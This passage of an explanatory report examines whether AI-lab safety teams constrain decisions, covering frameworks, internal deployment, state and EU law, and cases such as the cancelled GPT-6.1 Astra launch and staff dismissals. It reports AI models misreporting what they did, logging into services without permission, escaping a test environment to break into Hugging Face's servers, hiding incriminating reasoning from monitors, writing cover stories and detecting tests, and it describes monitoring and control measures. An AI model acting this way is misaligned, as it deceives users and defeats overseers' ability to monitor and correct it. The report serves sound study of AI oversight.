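These placements and scores are based on written rules, so they would overstate the safeguards at a company that ignored a detailed document and understate them at one with strong habits but a thin document. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. They also graded whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a committee made up of the chief executive's friends could earn full marks.

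The scores also depend on the criteria. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5. METR's comparison found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, because it recorded whether each company covered the subject, not how fully. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study's scores for Anthropic predate the third version of its policy, which introduced the Risk Reports.

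A company with a low score may therefore still have influential safety staff. The score means that outsiders, and perhaps new employees, cannot tell from the framework who would win an argument between a safety researcher and the head of a product.

### Models in use before release

Even if reviewers can veto a model's release, the company can keep using it internally. Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes, and reviewers block its launch. The company loses sales, but its engineers could keep using the model to write code and plan experiments. They might even use it more, because computing power that would have gone to the launch is now available. Unless reviewers can also block internal use, their veto protects customers but doesn't reduce the risk inside the company.

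That risk can be greater than the risk to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Anthropic recognises in its policy that a misaligned model could also manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence engineers use to judge whether those successors are safe. A review just before release would then come too late, because the reviewers might be relying on test results that an earlier model had altered.

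The most developed internal rules apply only to some models. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this covers any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses such risks, by which time staff may have used it for weeks. In the next Risk Report, the company assesses whether the decision to deploy the model was reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer could object before deployment, but only if Anthropic counts the deployment among the "relevant" decisions that the officer approves.

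OpenAI's governance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where it addresses the risk that they escape oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* goes further by requiring safeguards during the development of models at the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Below that threshold, it bans deploying High models without safeguards, which protects the outside world more clearly than it protects OpenAI from its own model.

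Formal review is strongest for decisions that people prepare well in advance, as with planned air strikes compared with dynamic ones, which are ordered at short notice. At an AI company, this makes review stronger for the public launch than for the decisions staff make every day about what to let an internal model do.

### What the law requires

Two American state laws address developers' internal use of their models: SB 53, California's transparency act for frontier AI, and the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI safety. Kwon and Casper examined the laws as they stood in January 2026. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. These developers must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and send regulators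 a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter.

Neither law defines "extensively". If ten engineers try a model for a week, a company could reasonably call it testing. If the model writes most of the company's code for six months, it is hard to call that anything but extensive use. But daily retraining and a series of small new permissions can move a model from the first situation to the second. The company decides which of these changes count as substantial, and regulators receive only its summaries, which they cannot independently check.

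The laws let companies choose who can stop a model. None of the duties Kwon and Casper describe gives a safety reviewer a veto or requires the reviewer to report to someone other than the product's managers. SB 53 does require a developer to comply with its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that wrote a reviewer's veto into its framework might therefore break the law by ignoring it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the veto out.

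OpenAI and Anthropic both separate their legal documents from their fuller safety policies. OpenAI's governance framework, which California law requires, refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how the company decides on deployment. The governance framework mentions recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group only "as available and appropriate". Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and covers legal requirements in other documents. It is therefore uncertain whether a regulator could act if OpenAI's executives bypassed the advisory group, or if Anthropic's chief executive overrode the Responsible Scaling Officer.

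AI companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing the largest risks throughout a model's life. As part of following the Code, OpenAI gave oversight to its Irish board. But companies must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model kept inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

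Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such a model. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial AI development should not count as scientific research. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

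If a company's procedure fails, an employee may have to take a concern elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and to update the employee monthly on the investigation. The law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That wording fits safety reviewers, but it might exclude an engineer on a product team who notices that colleagues have switched off a model's monitoring. RAISE requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent whistleblower protection in it.

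Anthropic's own promises cover more people. Any member of staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the scaling policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice if the published version left out something important. However, their protection depends on the policy, which the board can change on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

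## When have safety teams changed a lab's decision, and when were they overruled?

Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have helped change several important decisions since 2025. In the clearest case, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a finished model after it did badly in safety tests. But OpenAI has also released an update that its own testers had doubts about, disbanded a safety team that was short of computing power, and dismissed three safety researchers. Reviewers have mostly prevailed when they had measured results and the company could act on them without giving up much.

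These cases would be easy to compare if we knew what the reviewers found, what they asked for, who made the decision, what changed, and what the company or the reviewers lost as a result. Companies rarely disclose what their reviewers asked for or who made the final decision, so it is often hard to tell whether a safety team persuaded reluctant executives or just gave test results to executives who had no objections.

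### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. The Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release on safety grounds.

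Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

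Suppose a user asks such a model to check a month's invoices. One supplier's figures are missing, so the model logs in to the supplier's website with a password saved in the browser, then reports that all the figures were in the original files. The user never agreed to the login and has no easy way to find out about it.

It is not clear whether Jain's team asked for the cancellation or only reported that the model had failed. Under OpenAI's rules, the decision belonged to senior executives. Jain publicly defended the decision, saying that OpenAI cared about safety both while a model was still inside the company and after its release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

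The cancellation was badly timed for OpenAI, which could have announced the model the next day at DevDay, its developer conference (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had new models to use. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so the cancellation seems to have left the company without its best model on sale for a month or two.

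Commercial reasons partly supported the same decision. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email or code needs truthful reports of what the agent did. OpenAI had also spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into another company's servers, and a similar incident caused by a product on sale could have been much worse. But customers pay for models that can work unattended, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at that. A product manager who looked only at the capability scores would have seen an improvement and probably shipped the model.

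OpenAI had a finished model and a planned launch date, but it cancelled the launch after the model's safety tests went badly. This is the best evidence that safety staff have constrained a lab. Without a safety team, OpenAI might still have cancelled if product staff had found the same faults, but those faults are easy to miss because a model that misreports its own actions looks fine to anyone who relies on its reports.

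Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. A company that blocks only models worse than the last one could keep releasing models with the same serious faults. Jain also said that Astra was not reliable enough to release safely, which suggests that OpenAI applied some absolute standard as well. The comparison still matters because OpenAI had released the predecessor even though some of that model's test results were worrying.

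### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack abilities in its *Preparedness Framework*.

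According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, which OpenAI later explained included some of Astra's training. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its methods were safe.

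OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company also began to monitor far more of its models' activity, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used.

The new monitoring system gives staff the power to stop work. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

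Under this rule, a flagged training run stops unless someone shows that it is safe, whereas an ordinary review lets a run continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. A safety researcher who is unsure can therefore prevail over a colleague who wants to carry on. But the rule applies only after the detectors have raised an alarm, and the research team, which has the most to lose from a pause, shares the decision.

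The safety team deserves only part of the credit for this. Any company whose software had just broken into somebody else's servers would have tightened its security, if only because its lawyers and customers would have insisted. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The safety staff either had not asked for full coverage or had not got it, and full coverage came within weeks of the break-in.

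Other parts of the response are harder to explain as ordinary damage control. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, a demand much more likely to come from a safety researcher than a lawyer. The hold on the largest run also went well beyond fixing the security hole. So the incident probably made executives willing to accept new safety measures, and safety staff probably influenced which ones they adopted.

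OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, a few weeks after the pause. Transformer reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones, could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and was remarkably aware of being tested. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

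OpenAI said it responded to the risks with stricter isolation, better resistance to prompts designed to get round the model's rules, and a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. It also promised to monitor everything the model did, including its written reasoning, though monitoring the reasoning is less reassuring if the model can disguise it.

The launch shows that OpenAI will release a model despite serious adverse findings if it thinks it can manage them. It is not known whether executives overruled the safety team, which may have agreed that the safeguards were sufficient. The main difference with GPT-6.1 Astra may have been that the fault was in the model's own behaviour, and nobody had a safeguard ready to fix it.

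### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The older standard included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending against opportunistic attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The new standard was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

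Anthropic added a filter against misuse and limited the traffic leaving its systems, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). A model's weights are an enormous file, so if data can leave only slowly, a thief needs much longer to copy them and the company has more time to notice.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a TIME report that safety evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic itself said only that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the stricter protections.

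Under Anthropic's policy at the time, this uncertainty was enough to require the higher standard, which applied unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted to launch Opus 4 with the old safeguards, rather than on the evaluators.

The outcome also depended on what the tests found, so the review was not just a formality. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at the same time and released it under the older standard, according to the document it published with both models.

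The policy does not seem to have delayed Anthropic for long. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. The main drawbacks were presumably the staff time and computing power required, and the irritation of biologists whose legitimate questions set off the filter.

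Anthropic had commercial reasons to want some of these safeguards anyway. Its models' weights are among its most valuable property, and it would have paid to protect them from thieves even if nobody had worried about weapons. The filter is better evidence of constraint, because it costs money to run and most customers would never notice its absence. A reputation for caution may help to sell AI to businesses, but without its written rule, Anthropic could probably have left out the filter in May 2025 and kept that reputation by saying, truthfully, that it had not found the model to be over the threshold.

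However, such company policies remain voluntary, as the Forum post stresses, and Anthropic could have rewritten the rule before the launch. It also mattered that Anthropic could comply without giving up the model. Its safety staff were in much the same position as a military lawyer who suggests a smaller bomb for the same target.

### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, a month before Opus 4 came out, OpenAI overruled some of its own expert testers and released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version.

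The update turned out to flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that launching the update had been the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative concerns even if the measurements looked good.

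It is not known whether the testers asked for a delay or only mentioned their doubts. They were right, but they had only an impression to offer, while two sets of numbers were favourable. Users liked the flattery, so OpenAI had a strong short-term commercial reason to go ahead with the release. In the longer run, the decision embarrassed the company more than a delay of a few weeks would have.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later is consistent with the promise, because deception was one of the problems OpenAI had said would block a launch. But Jain had test results to cite, so the case does not show that a tester's hunch alone could now stop a launch.

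*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) had described the same difficulty years earlier, based on interviews with about 25 people in similar jobs, who worked on AI ethics mainly in technology companies. They struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and to put ethical concerns into the numbers their companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Few had formal authority, so raising a concern depended on someone being willing to take a personal risk.

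In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Many, including some who were fairly senior, could identify a problem but lacked the power to resolve it.

Both samples are small, and people who volunteer to talk about ethics at work may be unusually frustrated. Few of the participants reviewed frontier models. Still, a 2026 review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues found similar complaints, so the difficulty has persisted even as the work has become more professional. The studies also help to explain why testing for deception matters so much. With test results, reviewers can show people at a launch meeting that a score has got worse, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint.

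### The end of the Superalignment team

A company can also weaken a safety team by withholding the resources it needs, even if it never rejects the team's findings. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never came close to receiving that much.

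That month, the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike complained that OpenAI had neglected its safety culture in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) also quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over its priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point".

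OpenAI's leaders replied that they did not yet know when their models would reach their safety bar for release, and that delaying a launch to meet it was acceptable. They also announced a new Safety and Security Committee. At first its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee was supposed to examine.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was fit to publish. He had been prepared to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth rather than sign a promise never to criticise the company.

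Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo about the company's security after a major incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner later said that HR had formally warned him for sending it. OpenAI subsequently fired him over an alleged leak.

OpenAI also moved Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on catastrophic risks, to another job. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

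These accounts come from people who left unhappily, and staff who were content with OpenAI's approach had less reason to talk to reporters. Reorganising a team also doesn't necessarily end its work. But Leike and Sutskever were among the most senior reviewers any AI company has had, and they could not get OpenAI to keep a public promise. Seniority evidently doesn't help much when a team is competing for scarce chips with the people building the next product.

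Another difference from the later cases is that the reviewers wanted years of expensive research into models that did not exist yet. They had no failed test to show that a particular launch should wait.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A few days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

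All three had been close to the company's most sensitive safety work. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer or act. He and Balesni also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

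OpenAI responded on 9 October, the day after the three published a letter about their dismissal. It said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. ABC News noted that the company gave no more specific reasons.

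The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a much more detailed account in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied having leaked information to the press about new types of model that would be harder to monitor. They argued that the resulting article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models.

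Their explanations of the individual cases differ:

- **Korbak** wrote on social media that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he replied. The letter adds that the investigation was without precedent and that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which meant talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
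- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to end her access, and it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

The letter also mentions rumours that one or more of the researchers had shared a board-level memo. They say they had no chance to respond because OpenAI never raised this with them.

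They worried most about the effect on their former colleagues. They wrote that staff had been free to raise concerns and consult independent safety organisations, but were now afraid to do either. If employees could lose their jobs for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, they would be "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outsiders and to keep its promise of close access for independent evaluators. They also urged it not to pursue developments that would make frontier models even harder to monitor.

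Neither account settles what happened. OpenAI's is too general to check, although an employer may have good legal reasons for not publishing details of a dismissal. The researchers' account is specific, but they have an obvious interest in how the events are seen. The two accounts are closer than they seem on some points, since the researchers accept that they shared material with outsiders and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. They dispute whether any of this broke the rules at the time.

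OpenAI could also be right about the breach of policy while the researchers are right about the consequences of the dismissals. Whatever the company's motive, their colleagues would have reason to be cautious, because all they knew for certain was that three people whose jobs involved outside contacts had been dismissed. A researcher might now wait a week for written permission before asking METR about a strange test result, or decide not to ask. Outsiders could almost never detect such caution. The dismissal of the American armed forces' top lawyers in 2025 raised a similar worry, though the defence secretary openly criticised those lawyers' attitude to their work.

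In about a week, OpenAI gave up an important launch because of what safety tests had found and dismissed three people who worked on safety. That timing makes it hard to see the company as simply for or against its safety staff. Perhaps it accepts criticism more readily when the criticism stays internal. Jain's team reported its results to executives, who could decide what to do and how to announce it, while Korbak and Balesni were in regular contact with people whom those executives did not control. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also followed an alleged leak, but two episodes are too few to establish a pattern, and companies in every industry dismiss people for mishandling confidential information.

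### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

By late November, the disagreement had spread well beyond three people. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed that their employers' most powerful models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

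Some employees thought that researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model for more security work. This may be another case of reviewers changing a decision, but Anthropic gave too few details to tell what its reviewers had found or how long the delay lasted.

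Two dozen sources cannot show how common these doubts are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report is better evidence that the companies had not yet released their most powerful models, and that safety was an important reason. Holding those models back looks like a larger constraint than cancelling a single launch.

A company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use still runs the risks of internal deployment, so it has accepted only part of its reviewers' case. Employees who want training to stop would regard this as a defeat, while a reviewer worried mainly about terrorists using the model to make weapons would consider it almost a complete success.

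### What reviewers had when they prevailed

The table sets out the cases in which a company had to decide whether to fund, train or release something.

| Case | What reviewers found | What they asked for | Who decided | What changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Nobody knew how to control much more capable AI | The computing power OpenAI had promised | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI disbanded the team | Its leaders left |
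| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model felt slightly off | Unclear | OpenAI | Nothing until after the launch | A public reversal within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | They could not rule out serious help with weapons | Stricter safeguards, as the policy required | Anthropic | A filter and tighter security | Staff time and computing power |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Agents had broken out, and Astra might be a Critical cyber risk | Unclear | OpenAI | A two-week pause, a major run on hold and wider monitoring | Research delays and extra computing power |
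| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model was much harder to monitor | Unclear | OpenAI | More safeguards, but the launch went ahead | Extra monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and more unauthorised actions | Unclear | OpenAI | No launch | A month or two without a better model on sale |

Companies have good reason to publicise the launches they cancel, but the public usually learns that reviewers were overruled through leaks or resignations. The table also misses cases where reviewers changed a decision without publicity, as does the military record. It therefore cannot show how often reviewers win, but some features recur in the cases where they did.

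The reviewers who changed decisions had evidence that others in the company could not easily dismiss. Jain had two test results that had got worse, and after July OpenAI had a break-in to explain, whereas GPT-4o's testers had only an impression. Measured evidence is not sufficient, since OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also produced alarming results, but reviewers seem to have little chance of changing a decision without it.

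Rules that favoured caution when the evidence was unclear also helped. Anthropic's evaluators did not know whether Opus 4 was dangerous, and under the company's policy that was enough to bring in the stricter safeguards. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works the same way for a suspicious training run. The GPT-4o testers were uncertain too, but OpenAI treated their uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. A rule like Anthropic's may help a reviewer more than a senior job title, because it settles the burden of proof before a launch date puts everyone under pressure.

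The Hugging Face break-in probably made executives more willing to listen to safety reviewers. The August pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra both came within about three months of it. If executives listened mainly because they feared another incident, reviewers' influence may shrink as the memory fades, unless they get better rules written down first.

Most important, the companies could usually do what the reviewers wanted and still have a product to sell. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with a filter. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and had a successor ready by November. Military lawyers also seem to succeed mostly when the commander can follow their advice and still strike the target. The Superalignment team, by contrast, wanted a fifth of OpenAI's chips, and the company could not provide them without slowing its other work.

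OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run comes closest to an exception. The company could not simply sell something else instead, because it expects its next big improvement to come from a run of that size, and every month of waiting gives competitors time to catch up. When OpenAI announced the hold in August 2026, it gave no start date and said only that it wanted more evidence of alignment first.

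## Does having a safety team make risky AI development more acceptable?

A safety team very probably makes an AI company look more responsible, but it is much less clear that this has prevented any limits on AI. Some critics think looking responsible does so much harm that safety researchers should refuse to work at the leading labs. Their argument depends on how much less outsiders worry when a lab looks safe, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed.

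### The case against doing safety work at a lab

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and many of its readers consider careers in AI safety. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a user called Remmelt (2024) argued that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good, and gave four reasons.

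One argument is that safety research cannot catch up with AI development. Engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first narrowing what it is for, who will use it and where. A general-purpose AI model has no such limits, so it can fail in more ways than anyone can test. Its developers also keep making it larger and connecting it to more things. On this view, safety researchers add very little actual safety.

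Safety work also helps labs build products. Techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions make the model easier to sell, and a researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of developing it.

Competition also affects safety researchers' work and judgement. Managers can move them to commercial work, and long hours among highly paid colleagues are bad for anyone's judgement. Remmelt passed on a rumour that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on its Gemini models, but could not confirm it.

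The last reason is "safety-washing", a term modelled on greenwashing by polluting companies and ethics washing by companies that advertise their principles instead of changing their conduct. Looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. For example, an engineer who would never join a company that ignored the risks of AI might join one with a well-regarded safety team, then spend four years making its models more capable.

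In the comments on the post, Remmelt connected these reasons by distinguishing actual safety from perceived safety. A lab depends on its staff, investors, customers and regulators, who could slow it down if they thought it was dangerous. Remmelt thinks that outside limits are the only realistic way to make AI safer, and that fewer people will push for them if the lab looks safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with the argument, summarised it as the claim that safety teams improve a lab's perceived safety much more than its actual safety. Remmelt accepted this as a great summary.

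### Labs as ordinary companies

A second argument from the Forum concerns company policies and lobbying more than research. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role*, a July 2024 essay that also appeared on Dominik Hermle's Substack, argues that only large technology companies and investors can pay for the computing power needed to build frontier models, and that they expect a return. A lab that seemed willing to shelve a model worth billions for altruistic reasons would lose its funding to a less scrupulous competitor. So even a lab whose founders care about safety has to behave like any other profit-maximising company.

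The essay concludes that a lab's unusual corporate structure and its safety framework will last only until they become expensive. Its example is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, when Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power within hours. The essay also treats a lab's policy work as lobbying. Legislators know to discount what lobbyists from other industries tell them, but AI companies' proposals face less suspicion because the companies recruit many of their policy staff from the safety movement and stay close to it.

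Safety frameworks then do harm even if nobody breaks them, because they give politicians the impression that the companies have the problem under control. The essay advises legislators to write safety laws from scratch rather than turn the companies' own policies into law, since a company will mostly offer rules that it can evade or that its competitors would find harder to follow.

Unlike Remmelt, the essay says technical safety work inside companies remains valuable, because companies want safe products too. In its view, a researcher who finds out why a model deceives users does good, while a colleague who presents the company's safety framework to legislators may do harm.

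AI labs are arguably not ordinary companies. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike ordinary companies, raise billions from investors who want profits and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice for humanity's benefit. But they regard this arrangement as a deep and possibly unmanageable conflict, so they don't suggest that it is a dependable safeguard. *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* also warns against simply modelling AI developers as profit-maximisers. A reader replied that the labs' enormous spending gives them every reason to keep investors happy, whatever their legal form.

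OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits either view, since the company had commercial as well as safety reasons for it.

### What the defenders reply

Derek Shiller, another Forum user, asked Remmelt whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt answered that the labs should stop hiring for "close-to-ceremonial roles" and admit that they were scaling recklessly, but added that this was not going to happen. That is a large concession, because if the labs will keep hiring safety staff anyway, a researcher who turns down the job probably leaves it to someone less able or less worried.

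Cotton-Barratt argued that investors and regulators can see whether a lab has a safety team but can hardly tell a good team from a mediocre one. If so, a talented researcher who declines to join makes the lab less safe without making it look less safe. Remmelt called this a fair argument and promised to think about it. The argument applies to one person's career decision but not to a mass refusal, which outsiders would notice.

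Shiller added that even insiders in a largely ceremonial role learn what is going on at the leading labs and can use that knowledge later. They can also record their concerns in writing and expose reckless behaviour that outsiders would never hear about. They would also be in place if the company's internal politics changed. Remmelt replied that the politics had so far changed only under competitive pressure, and for the worse.

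Defenders also expect insiders to influence their colleagues. Shiller thought people who build models would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with a colleague who worried about those risks. Cotton-Barratt added that a lab whose staff took risks seriously might react faster when a system showed troubling signs. This is plausible, but colleagues can also influence the insiders. After Israeli military lawyers began to sit with commanders regularly, they came to describe their job in terms closer to the commanders' own.

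Cotton-Barratt was more optimistic than Remmelt about the research itself. In his view, safety methods only need to work until AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves, so they don't have to work on arbitrarily powerful AI. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were still relying on some version of this hope.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, advertised posts at the labs on its job board. Remmelt complained that the board presented jobs in IT support and prompt engineering as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. The organisation removed two of the listings Remmelt had objected to but kept most of the others.

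This dispute is some of the better evidence for the claim about recruitment, because an organisation worried about AI catastrophe was sending applicants to the companies building the technology, including for commercial jobs. But it doesn't show how many of those applicants would have stayed away from a lab with no safety team.

### How much reassurance is too much?

Cotton-Barratt accepted that Remmelt's conclusion would follow if safety teams improved appearances much more than actual safety. But he doubted that they do, and thought it implausible that the labs should spend less on safety.

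An example with invented numbers shows what the critics need to establish. Suppose a lab has no safety team and there is a 20 per cent chance that the government imposes strict limits, which would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 80 per cent. The expected risk is then 84 per cent of what it would be with no chance of limits.

Adding a safety team that cuts the risk by 5 per cent does net harm only if the team's presence reassures people so much that the chance of strict limits falls below about 14.5 per cent. If the team cuts the risk by 20 per cent, it does net good even if it removes any chance of limits, because the risk is then 80 per cent of the original level. If the team doesn't cut the risk at all, even the slightest reassurance is harmful.

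If Remmelt's pessimism about safety research is justified, that does not by itself make the work harmful, as Cotton-Barratt said. But the less the research is likely to achieve, the less reassurance it can produce before it does more harm than good. The harm also depends on how likely strict limits were in the first place, which is unknown, because a safety team could do little to prevent a law that was never going to pass.

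### What legislators did

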